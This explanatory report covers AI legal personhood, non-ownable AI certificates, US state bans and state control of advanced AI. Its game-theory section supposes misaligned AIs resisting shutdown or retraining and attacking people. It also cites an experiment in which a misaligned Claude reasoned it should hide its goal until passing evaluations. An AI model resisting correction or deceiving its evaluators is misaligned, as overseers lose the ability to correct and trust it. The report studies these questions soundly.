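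No country or state appears to have adopted a legal status that bars anyone from owning an AI system, or drafted a bill to create one. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that the law classes AI systems as objects everywhere it has ruled on the matter. Some American legislators want to make this explicit. Missouri's *HB 1769* would declare all AI systems non-sentient and deny them any form of personhood. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* quotes a similar ban on AI personhood in Ohio's House Bill 469. According to the commentary *Ohio House Bill 469*, that bill would also treat any property an AI system seemed to own as belonging to the person responsible for the system.

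### If a system has interests of its own

The moral argument for the certificate applies to any AI system that is a moral patient, meaning that what happens to it matters for its own sake. The owner of such a system can legally delete it, change its goals or work it without pause for reasons unrelated to its interests. If it is wrong to treat a being with interests this way, nobody should have the legal power to do so.

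Farm animals are a problem for this argument. Most people accept both that cows can suffer and that farmers may own them. A law against cruelty, like the Robot Welfare Act that Kurki imagines, could protect AI systems while still allowing people to own them. To show that ownership itself is wrong, supporters need to argue either that owning cows is wrong too, as some philosophers do, or that certain AI systems have something cows lack, such as long-term plans that an owner would frustrate.

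Freedom might also benefit an AI system less than it benefits a person. A freed person can leave a bad master and earn a living elsewhere, but a freed system might lose the only company with a reason to pay for its electricity. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too?* cites a more optimistic view from the Sentience Institute, that legal rights made previously powerless groups of people better off and would probably do the same for other sentient beings.

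Nobody knows whether any AI system is a moral patient. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* notes that some experts, including Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, think AI might be conscious now or become so. Brensing applies the precautionary principle, which in environmental policy allows action to prevent serious or irreversible harm before scientists are certain it will occur. He concludes that societies need not recognise artificial persons, but should prepare options beyond complete control and complete exclusion.

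That seems right, but it falls well short of requiring non-ownable status. The opposite mistake would also do harm. If a society certified a million systems that felt nothing, it would give up computing power and some of its ability to switch off dangerous machines without benefiting anyone.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for AI rights without asking whether AI can feel anything. They consider systems close to human ability whose goals differ from those of their owners. A company will want to replace such a system with one that serves it better, and the law allows this. Being switched off or retrained would stop the system from pursuing its goals, so it has a reason to resist. Because governments would help the company, the system also has a reason to act against people in general.

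Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players. Each can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. In each cell, the AIs' payoff comes first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side ignores it, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

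A right not to be deleted would be a fragile solution to this. In a second version of the game, humans respect that right but make the AIs work for them, which gives the AIs 1,500 and the humans 3,500. The AIs prefer this to a war worth 1,000, and the humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have only 3,999 to divide. They cannot give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000, so the arrangement collapses. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw a right that cost them money, and the AIs would expect this. A certificate that only stopped people from selling or deleting a system would have much the same weakness.

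Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their game-theory example, each trade gives both sides a payoff of only 3, but they can keep trading, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
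|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs trade | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by keeping the peace if the other does, but it should still attack if it expects to be attacked, so each has to trust the other. The longer a side expects trade to last, the less trust it needs. A side that expects 1,667 trades should attack if it puts the chance of being attacked above about 0.1%. If it expects 2,000 trades, worth 6,000, it can tolerate a chance of up to 50%. Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights while AIs are still weak, partly because humans would be giving something up, which would make their intention to cooperate believable.

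The model also leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades, which is too optimistic. If each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking would yield more. Trading yields more only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade.

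Humans also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people might still have something to sell even if AI became better at every task. They imagine an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers and which is short of chips. It would do better to hire people to maintain its servers than to use computing power on steering robots. An AI that was short of energy would have the opposite incentive, because people need energy to live. The safety argument therefore depends partly on whether chips or energy are scarcer.

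As evidence that trade discourages violence, proponents cite research showing that Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where the two groups historically traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they may not apply to AI systems, because humans cannot copy themselves and grow stronger only slowly. Even among humans the effect has limits, since Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before fighting in the First World War.

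A sceptic can also question the model's assumption that war is practically certain without rights, which means that rights can hardly make it more likely. Anyone who expects people to keep control of such systems by other means will see more danger in letting the systems get rich. Salib and Goldstein accept that the situation without rights, which they call the state of nature, could be a different game from the one they model. The forum post *From Conflict to Coexistence* found almost no formal models of humans and AGI, so there is little other work to compare theirs with.

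An AI system could have the proposed rights and still be owned, but the rights would have to be enforceable against its owner. Roman masters often let a slave manage a fund, but it legally belonged to the master, who could take it back. An AI in that position could not count on keeping what it earned. An owner who can no longer take a system's earnings, delete it at will or forbid it to work for others has few of the powers of ownership left.

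### Keeping a system out of anyone's hands

The third argument is that certification would prevent companies and states from gaining power by acquiring ownership of AI systems. A company can now buy a rival's best model, and a state can take over a company to get one. Neither could acquire title to a system that nobody may own. A developer's creditors could not sell the system to the highest bidder, and a president could not use the purchase power described earlier to acquire it.

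However, a system can be controlled without being owned, as the June order against Fable 5 showed. Whoever spoke for a certified system might control it as directors control a nonprofit, and a thief with a copy of the weights could run it illegally. Non-ownable status would therefore protect a system from purchase, bankruptcy and lawful expropriation, but much less from orders or theft. A later legislature could also repeal that status.

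### Which rights belong in the bundle

These arguments do not all support the same certificate. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) extend the idea of personhood as a bundle, arguing that a society can separate its parts and recombine them for a particular purpose. They suggest, for example, that an AI could be subject to penalties without having a vote. The table's middle column follows Salib and Goldstein's positions, and the other two are inferences from the arguments above.

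| Part of the bundle | Moral argument | Safety argument | Argument about power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may sell or seize the system | Yes | Useful, but not enough | Yes |
| It may own money and make contracts | If this serves its interests | Yes | Yes, so that it can support itself |
| It may sue those who harm it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It may copy itself freely | Unclear | No | Yes, since many copies are harder to capture |
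| It may keep its workings private | If it values privacy | No | Yes |
| It may vote | Unclear | No firm view | No |

The sharpest conflict is over privacy. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs might have to log how they use computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. That would make it easier to catch an AI preparing an attack, but it would also give the government a working copy of a system it was not supposed to control.

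### Designing the certificate

**The test** for certification would depend on which argument legislators accepted. The moral argument calls for evidence of consciousness, or of the ability to feel pain and pleasure. Salib and Goldstein would grant rights once an AI's behaviour showed that it could reliably use them to its own advantage. Current systems sometimes fail that test. Salib and Goldstein cite a customer who talked a company's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. A shrewd trading program that felt nothing might pass their test and fail the moral one, while a simple system that could suffer might do the reverse.

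Neither test could rely on what a system said about itself. Models learn from human writing, so they can describe pain whether or not they feel any, and a developer can train them to claim or deny it. A capable system might also recognise that it was being tested. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude, which reasoned that it should hide its goal until it had passed its evaluations. Public sympathy is no more reliable. The Future of Life Institute reports that over a hundred people attended a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet when Anthropic retired it, but their attachment is weak evidence about the model itself.

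Neither a system's developer nor an agency that buys AI should certify it. The developer might want to keep a valuable asset or get rid of a dangerous one. The choice between a panel of scientists and an elected body depends on whether certification confers personhood or recognises it. Leibo and colleagues argue that a community confers personhood because it is useful, and that science cannot discover who has it. Alexander and colleagues distinguish companies, which the law creates, from human beings, whose personhood the law only recognises. If certification recognises personhood, expertise should count for more. In either case, the system would need what Leibo and colleagues call an address, such as an entry in a public register, so that courts and customers could find it.

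**The guardian** would represent a system that could not represent itself. Tribes help to choose the people who act for the Whanganui River, but an AI system has no similar community to do this. If its developer chose the guardian, the developer might keep most of the control it had as owner. A court could appoint the guardian instead, and the system could be allowed to ask for a replacement. Even a system that could usually represent itself might need a guardian while it was switched off or when people disputed whether its judgment was sound.

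**Revocation** shows most clearly that the status mixes two legal traditions. Brensing points out that a legislature can grant legal powers conditionally and withdraw them, whereas people usually think of moral status as unconditional. Alexander and colleagues call the standing of human beings "legal identity", which brings freedom from slavery and a right to due process, and ends only with death. A certificate based on the moral argument could fairly be withdrawn if the examiners were mistaken, but not as a punishment, because a moral patient that breaks the law is still a moral patient. A certificate meant only to encourage cooperation could be conditional on good behaviour. Under either version, a court could fine or restrain a system without letting anyone own it.

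Deciding how to count copies is the hardest part of the design. Suppose a certified system makes 10,000 copies of itself in an afternoon. If each copy counts separately, the system has created 10,000 new entities with rights. If they all count as one, a mistake by one copy could cost the others their savings. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies would act as a single decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate. Both authors oppose letting AIs copy themselves without oversight. Leibo and colleagues focus on long-running agents that keep memories, rather than on the underlying models.

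A register could follow that approach by certifying one agent, with its memories, and requiring permission for each new copy. But if the agent is a moral patient, an unauthorised copy presumably is too, and deleting the copy would be as bad as deleting the original. The developer may also have thousands of uncertified agents running on the same weights. If the certificate covers the weights, the developer loses its whole product because of one agent, but if it covers only the agent, the developer still owns systems that are nearly identical to it.

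### Who would pay to build one?

Investors have little reason to finance a system they will lose as soon as it succeeds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system would cost $100 million to build and bring in $150 million if the developer could keep it, but has a 40% chance of qualifying for a certificate and leaving before it earns anything. The expected income is 60% of $150 million, or $90 million, which is less than the cost, so the developer would not build the system.

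A legislature could let the developer recover its costs from the certified system's later earnings. If the developer were sure of recovering its $100 million, its expected income would rise to $130 million, and the project would be worthwhile again. But a worker who has to pay off the cost of its own creation resembles an indentured labourer. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* lists indenture among the forms of unfree labour that have harmed economic growth and technological progress, and warns that an economy of owned AGIs would do the same harm. That argument concerns how well workers do once they exist. AI developers also need a financial reason to create them, because they have investors to repay, whereas parents raise children without expecting a return.

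The objection is weaker if certificates are rare, because companies could still own the ordinary systems that earn most of the money. Companies might then train their systems to fall just short of the standard. That would be a good result if the test measured consciousness, since there would be fewer beings to mistreat, but if it measured only outward signs, companies would learn to hide them.

In the United States, a company that lost ownership of a system through certification would probably claim just compensation, which supporters of the moral argument may find hard to accept. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

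### Mistakes and evasion

No test of consciousness has general support. Salib and Goldstein list theories that tie consciousness to the flow of information, quantum effects in the brain and the body's relationship with the world, as well as the view that it is an illusion. Even a good test would wrongly certify many systems if few were conscious. Suppose that 10 systems out of 10,000 are moral patients and that the test is right 95% of the time. It would certify nine or ten of them and about 500 others, so about 98% of the certificates would be wrong. In reality, nobody could measure the error rate, because there is no independent way to check the answers.

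Supporters can reply that wrongly protecting 500 machines may be better than mistreating ten beings that suffer. That depends on how great a burden protection imposes, and the reply supports undemanding measures, such as storing a retired model instead of deleting it, better than it supports giving up ownership. Salib and Goldstein's behavioural test avoids the question of whether a system is conscious, but a certificate based on that test would no longer rest on the moral argument.

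Developers could also use the certificate to avoid liability. A company with a profitable but dangerous system might apply for one, give up ownership and keep using the system's services under a contract. If the system then caused more damage than it could pay for, its victims would be no better off than those of a poorly funded automated company.

Leibo and colleagues suggest borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize an AI's working capital or "arrest" its software. Alexander and colleagues interpret the ship cases differently, saying that courts use the procedure to reach people who are absent or unknown and do not treat the ship itself as responsible. A court can sell an arrested ship to pay the victims, but nobody may buy a non-ownable system, so its victims could take only its money.

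It would be safer to make insurance a condition of the certificate and to keep the developer liable for faults that came from training. The holding company in Brensing's scheme would bear ultimate liability, but it would also own the business that the AI ran. A company that remained liable without owning anything would still want some control over the system, and the certificate would mean less as that control increased.

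### The landlord's power

A certified system would still need chips, and somebody else would probably own them. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that finds its own funding, pays for its own servers and outlives its creator. To use invented figures, suppose such a system earns $60,000 a month by checking insurance claims. It spends $40,000 on renting computing power and another $8,000 on its liability insurance and guardian.

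| Situation | Monthly earnings | Computing | Insurance and guardian | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers compete | $60,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| One other supplier, costly to move to | $60,000 | $46,500 | $8,000 | $5,500 |
| No other supplier | $60,000 | $52,000 | $8,000 | Nothing |
| Suppliers compete, but a newer model takes a third of its business | $40,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 | A loss of $8,000 |

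In the second case, the other supplier charges $44,000 a month and moving would cost $60,000, or $2,500 a month over two years. The current supplier can therefore charge up to $46,500 a month before moving would save the system money. If there is no other supplier, the current one can take the system's whole surplus, as an owner would. The supplier could also threaten to switch the system off unless it did particular work, or could copy the system's weights.

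Savings would help, since after two good years the system would have $288,000, enough to cover six months of costs with no income. Buying its own hardware would be harder. If the machines cost $1.2 million, it would need more than eight years of surpluses, and much better chips would be on sale by then.

The last row of the table, where the system's earnings fall by 5% a month while its costs stay the same, may be the most realistic. That decline is mild given how fast AI prices have fallen, yet the system would be losing money by the fifth month. A company would upgrade its model. But Salib and Goldstein would forbid an AI to improve itself without human oversight, so a certified system might need a regulator's permission to stay in business.

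People also depend on landlords and employers, and nobody concludes that this makes them property. Unlike an evicted tenant, however, an AI system that cannot pay its supplier stops running, although somebody can restart it later if its file survives. Legislators could require suppliers to give several months' notice and to hand a stored copy to the guardian, which would cost little.

A certified system would also be easier to punish because it would depend on hardware. AI Frontiers suggests that a judge could cut off computing power to an AI that broke the law, though nobody yet knows whether that prospect would change its behaviour. The main weakness of non-ownable status is that a supplier could cut off that computing power too. A public computing centre could host certified systems that had nowhere else to run, but the state would then be able to shut them down.

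## The case against any legal personality for AI

Many people would refuse AI systems any legal standing, even the limited kind that would only let someone sue them. In a June 2026 poll cited by Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control. Only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Four American states have already passed laws denying AI systems any such standing.

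Opponents of legal personality for AI start from different premises, so an answer that satisfies one may not satisfy another. Some think legal personality for AI would be bad for the people the law already protects, some fear losing control of AI, and some believe that rights belong to human beings by nature.

### Who answers for the damage

Courts usually make someone pay for harm only if that person intended it or failed to take reasonable care. This is hard to prove when an AI system has learned its behaviour and nobody can reconstruct why it acted as it did, a problem lawyers call the responsibility gap. Supporters of legal personality for AI want to close the gap by making the system itself liable, but opponents expect that to widen it.

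In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to identify her correctly. Uber settled with her family, and a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. If the software had been a legal person, the prosecutor might have charged it as well, but convicting it would not have punished anyone who could have made the car safer.

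The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the best-known case against legal personality for AI in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), while the European Union was considering electronic persons. They accept that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, because legal personality is a fiction that lawmakers use when it helps. But they think the law should mainly serve the people it already recognises. Companies could use an AI person to shield themselves from liability, and the AI might violate other people's rights without anyone being able to hold it to account. They think protecting the very doubtful moral interests of machines does not justify these risks.

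Governments have also used a legal person to shield themselves from liability. More than 20 of them belonged to the International Tin Council, which bought tin to keep the price up and ran out of money in 1985, owing about £900 million. Its creditors sued the member governments. In 1989 Britain's highest court ruled that the Council was a separate legal person and that its members did not owe its debts. The governments eventually settled for £182.5 million, about a fifth of the total.

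Brakel expects companies to use legal personality for AI to avoid responsibility. A firm could set up an AI entity, have it make decisions the firm would consider too risky to make itself, and let it fail. A government might blame a weapon for a war crime. Brakel wants the law to keep treating AI systems as tools so that the companies behind them remain responsible.

However, a ban on AI personhood would not stop a firm from shifting risk to a poorly funded subsidiary, as it already can. Brakel makes the comparison with subsidiaries himself. According to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, Ohio's House Bill 469 would ban AI personhood but also protect parent companies from claims over AI harm unless there was evidence of intentional wrongdoing.

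Since 1 January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, which may include showing that the defendant was careless. Strict liability would go further and make the owner pay even if it had been careful, as the law often does with people who keep wild animals. Being able to sue the AI as well would then help the victim only if the AI had money of its own and the owner could not be found or could not pay.

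### Can anyone punish software?

Brakel says nobody knows whether taking money from an AI system is anything like fining a person, or whether the threat of being switched off deters it as prison deters people, so treating such a system as responsible is a fiction. John Ehrett, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, adds that it isn't clear what a court would be punishing. A chatbot is a way of using a model that runs across many data centres, and either the chatbot or the model might count as the offender.

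Ehrett compares AI systems with two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy. In the 2010s the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal welfare group, asked New York courts to treat the chimpanzees as legal persons and release them from unlawful detention. It argued that chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors, plan, communicate and punish those who break the group's rules. An appeals court refused because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer for their actions. Ehrett thinks the same reasoning rules out personhood for AI.

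But infants are legal persons, even though they cannot bear legal duties either. The court's reasoning is a good argument against putting an AI system on trial, but it needs a further premise about human beings to rule out giving the system legal protection.

An AI Frontiers article replies that an entity can respond to penalties without being conscious, as companies do when they are fined. An AI agent with its own goals might likewise try to avoid losing the money or computing power it needed to pursue them. The article concedes that fines on companies work through people, who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders.

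For now, the opponents of legal personality have the stronger argument. A penalty deters an AI system only if the system expects it, wants to avoid it and can change its behaviour accordingly. A company that pays for its model's mistakes can retrain the model and correct every copy it runs. The balance might change if AI agents pursued lasting goals with money they controlled. Experiments could then test whether the threat of a fine changed their behaviour.

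Brakel also argues that AI differs from a river or a company because it can be copied. Someone could produce millions of nearly identical systems overnight, which would make "one person, one vote" meaningless and let AI systems flood public debate. He expects them to challenge even a rule requiring labels on AI-generated content in court. The copying argument is a strong one against political rights, but a legislature could grant legal personality without them. AI Frontiers suggests specific bans on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts and the stock market.

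Brakel says the thin legal personality that companies have stops well short of free speech, but American companies have broad speech rights, which the Supreme Court extended in *Citizens United* (2010). AI companies can try to use those rights even if their systems are not legal persons. When the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued Character.AI in 2024, the company's lawyers argued that the Constitution protects speech whatever its source. The judge, Anne Conway, was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she did not rule that it wasn't. A ban on AI personhood would not prevent the company from making that argument.

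### Rights that belong to human beings

The Institute for Family Studies makes an argument from natural rights. Ehrett argues that when the United States was founded, people understood a right as part of what a human being is: human beings have a right to speak because they are by nature creatures who speak freely, and God is the author of that nature. A government can violate such a right but cannot abolish it. On this view, no improvement in AI could give a machine natural rights, and neither could finding a way to punish it.

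Ehrett also warns against basing personhood on mental ability. If machines could earn personhood by passing cognitive tests, people might come to see someone with an intellectual disability as less of a person. This is a serious objection to any scheme that awards personhood for performance, including one that certifies AI systems that behave capably enough. Supporters could reply that every human would remain a person regardless of ability, but Ehrett is worried about attitudes as much as legal status.

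He thinks legal recognition would also make relationships with AI seem normal and leave people lonelier. He cites a survey in which 25% of young American adults believed AI could replace real-life romance. Those respondents formed that view while the law treated AI as property, so refusing AI legal personality seems unlikely to change it much.

Companies have no human nature either, yet they are legal persons. Ehrett answers that early American companies had only the powers in their charters, and that courts have since given them too many rights. But if a legislature may create a limited legal person for business, the natural-rights argument does not rule out creating one for AI. It shows at most that such a person would have no natural rights, and only to readers who accept its account of human nature.

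*Legal Personhood of Potential People* says that Idaho and Utah deny AI personhood but have passed laws declaring embryos to be people, and asks how legislators justify the difference. If embryos are persons because of what they could become, some future AI might qualify too. Ehrett's view avoids this difficulty because it depends on an embryo already being human.

### What the state bans forbid

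Idaho passed the first ban on AI personhood, by 50 votes to 17 in the House and 30 to 5 in the Senate (Idaho Legislature, *House Bill 720*, 2022). The governor signed the bill on 31 March 2022 and it took effect on 1 July; AI Frontiers wrongly dates it to late 2022. The two-sentence text, in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" and preserves the status of companies, towns and other bodies that Idaho already recognised.

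Idaho lawmakers were reacting mainly to campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals, and AI was almost an afterthought. The Idaho Freedom Foundation supported the bill as a defence of the right to own property, including animals, natural resources and technology.

North Dakota's ban on AI personhood became law in April 2023. Its sponsor, Cole Christensen, spoke of protecting the rights of human beings (Bloomberg Law, *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023). He also said groups like the World Economic Forum wanted to "phase out" Congress and the state legislatures (Bloomberg Law, *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*). Utah followed in 2024 with a law that stops any government body from recognising AI as a legal person (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*).

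The first version of Tennessee's bill also defined "life" and "natural person". According to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), its sponsors, Representative Michele Reneau and Senator Mark Pody, wanted to protect inalienable human rights and to separate machines from "God-created life", respectively. On 6 April 2026 the Senate cut the bill down to a statement that "person" in Tennessee law does not include AI, software, hardware or any type of machine, according to LegiList's *SB 837*. LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* dates final passage to 23 April, and FastDemocracy records the bill as Public Chapter 781 on 28 April, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending in June.

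| State | What the law or bill forbids | Declares AI non-sentient? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Personhood for AI, animals, objects and parts of the environment | No | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Legal personhood for AI | No | Law since April 2023 |
| Utah | Recognition of AI as a legal person by any government body | No | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Treating AI or any machine as a "person" in state law | No | Law since April 2026 |
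| Ohio (HB 469) | Personhood, marriage, owning property, running a company | Yes | Apparently not passed; lapses at the end of the year |
| Missouri (HB 1769) | Much the same as Ohio's bill | Yes | Did not pass in the 2026 session |
| Wisconsin (AB 959) | Marriage and any other legal rights or responsibilities | Yes | Did not pass in the 2026 session |

The Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, gives practical and religious reasons for it. He told Fox News (*Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*) that he wanted a human to be liable for any misconduct. He also wants to keep AI from acquiring a spouse's powers, such as making medical decisions. His religious argument is that God made only humans in his image, and he has added that a donkey able to speak would still not be human.

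Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it had not become law by September. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Ehrett, who broadly supports Ohio's bill, points out that nobody passes laws saying hammers are not persons. He worries that such bills make AI sound like more than a tool, and that Ohio's definition of AI might cover a calculator.

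The four laws in force would not clearly stop someone from registering an ordinary company and letting AI agents run it. The company would be the legal person, and AI Frontiers notes that these laws do not address whether non-persons may run one. Ohio's bill addresses this by barring AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers.

### What US courts have looked for

AI systems already have no rights under American law, so the main effect of the bans is to stop judges from recognising them as persons. A legal scholar studied US decisions on artificial entities from 1809 onwards to see how judges might approach that question. The scholar searched for "legal person" and related terms until no new results appeared, left out cases about fetuses and abortion, and found 53 cases from federal and state courts. The scholar then labelled each reason the courts gave and identified 32 conditions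 for personality.

Courts relied most often on a statute that made the entity a person, which they mentioned in 47% of the cases. They mentioned the entity's right to sue and be sued in 40%, and in 15% they inferred personality from a statute that did not expressly mention the entity. Autonomy, which many academic writers treat as central, was a condition in only one case (2%). Intelligence and awareness were almost absent. A quarter of the decisions from lower state courts mentioned that the entity was made up of individuals, which is true of a company but not of an AI system.

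Some of this reasoning is circular. The ability to sue comes with legal personality, so a court that infers personality from that ability assumes what it was supposed to decide.

The scholar concludes that the decisions prevent courts from making AI a legal person and should make legislators hesitate. The first conclusion is roughly right, although "prevent" is too strong when courts have applied many different conditions without explaining their choice. The second does not follow, because if courts mostly leave the matter to statute, legislators can decide it either way. The courts' silence about awareness is unsurprising, since the cases concerned companies and similar bodies, and counting how often a court mentions a condition does not show how much it mattered.

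### Are the bans premature?

An AI Frontiers article argues that the bans on AI legal personality rule out legal tools before anyone knows whether they will be needed. A limited legal status might, for example, let a court take an advanced agent's assets when no human was clearly at fault for the harm it did. The article does not recommend personality for today's language models, because existing law can deal with the harm they cause. It calls for committees and small trials to study the question for later agents.

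A legislature can repeal a ban on AI legal personhood, although The Regulatory Review says that such laws settle the question permanently. A state that wanted to let AI agents hold assets would need a new law anyway, to set out who could register an agent and how much insurance it needed, and that law could also lift the ban. Until then, the ban mainly stops judges from recognising AI personhood without legislation, and the court decisions give little reason to expect that they would. Repeal could still be politically difficult, particularly where sponsors have presented the ban as a religious principle.

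The bans also achieve little. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a report on bills in 12 states, found nearly identical wording in many of them, almost no organised opposition and little input from experts. It argues that denying personhood is unlikely to stop a child from becoming attached to a chatbot. New York addressed that problem directly in October 2026, with a law that stops a chatbot from giving users under 18 the impression that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions (Khaleej Times, *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots*, 2026).

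Opponents' strongest argument is that a solvent person or company must answer for what an AI system does. AI Frontiers accepts that a badly designed legal status could weaken human accountability, and nobody has shown that today's systems respond to legal penalties. This justifies refusing personality to current systems, and later to any system without enough money or insurance behind it, but not ruling out every future form of personality. Only the natural-rights argument is meant to rule out every form, and even that argument allows a limited status like a company's.

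The declarations that AI is not sentient are much harder to defend. Experts disagree about whether a computer could ever be conscious, and a vote by the Ohio or Wisconsin legislature cannot settle the question. Claggett's claim that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient" is a prediction about machines nobody has built. If he is wrong, Ohio's declaration, which would apply for all purposes of state law, could obstruct even a simple law against cruelty to AI systems. A ban on personality also does not need such a declaration, since Idaho and Tennessee wrote theirs without one.

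## Whether state control makes advanced AI safer or concentrates power

Supporters of nationalisation think a government would handle dangerous AI more carefully than a company that has to satisfy investors. Ackerman, for example, does not trust a few rich owners with something he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. Opponents expect that a government would also rush, but in secret, and would gain enormous power over its citizens. Much of this dispute depends on factual questions: whether a government could protect model weights from spies, whether a national project would speed up the race with China, whether officials would make better safety decisions than executives, and whether the people in charge could use the system to seize power.

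### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks what would change if the United States and its allies merged all their work on AGI into a single project. The research group's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power, but the group thinks nobody should be confident either way.

The number of AI projects is separate from who owns them. A government can own competing laboratories, as the United States did in 1952 when it opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to challenge Los Alamos. Competition between private companies could also end with a single winner. According to Inc. Russia, citing The Information, Sam Altman described to OpenAI's staff a scenario in which one developer's self-improving AI would give it enough economic power to cut off everyone else's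 computing.

Forethought does not think a single AGI project is inevitable. Two projects can survive commercially if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, and a government can meet its military needs through contracts. Regulators could require the leading developer to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best model, to stop it from getting too far ahead.

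*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with lightly regulated companies like today's. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to escape human control by default.

| Risk | Lightly regulated companies | US national project |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | High | High |
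| Terrorists or others misuse it | High | Low |
| War between great powers | Medium | High |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or another harmful lock-in | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgments, and the national project rates better than the companies in only one row. Forethought also leans against a single project, though it puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. But a reader who fears bioterrorism most could accept every rating and still want a national project.

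Barnett and Scher also list seven ways for such a project to fail, from losing its lead over China to an authoritarian power grab. Any one of them would stop it achieving its goals. If each had an independent 10% chance of happening, the project would succeed about 48% of the time, falling to about 21% if each had a 20% chance. The risks are probably not independent, since a project with good leaders would avoid several at once. Private companies also face some of the same dangers.

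### Could a government protect the weights better?

The argument for having states secure advanced AI starts from the companies' weak security. In December 2026 Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level three of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that security at this level can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by the most capable states. Reuters could not verify the ratings, which came from two unnamed people. Anthropic did not claim to be safe from such states, and said that defending against them needed more investment and cooperation with the government.

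Supporters of a single government project argue that it would lose fewer secrets. A government has expert defenders and secret knowledge of what foreign spies can do, and a single project would give attackers fewer separate security systems to target.

The last step is doubtful because governments with excellent spies have often failed to protect their own secrets. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, let most workers know only what their own jobs required. Even so, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently did much the same. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy, and it came about four years before the date American intelligence had thought most likely. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet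 Union a year or two. Fuchs confessed only in 1950, and the United States never prosecuted Hall.

Stolen model weights could be worse than a stolen bomb design. After stealing the US design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, but a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model at once. A closer comparison is the theft of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the tools in 2016, and in 2017 North Korean hackers used one in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

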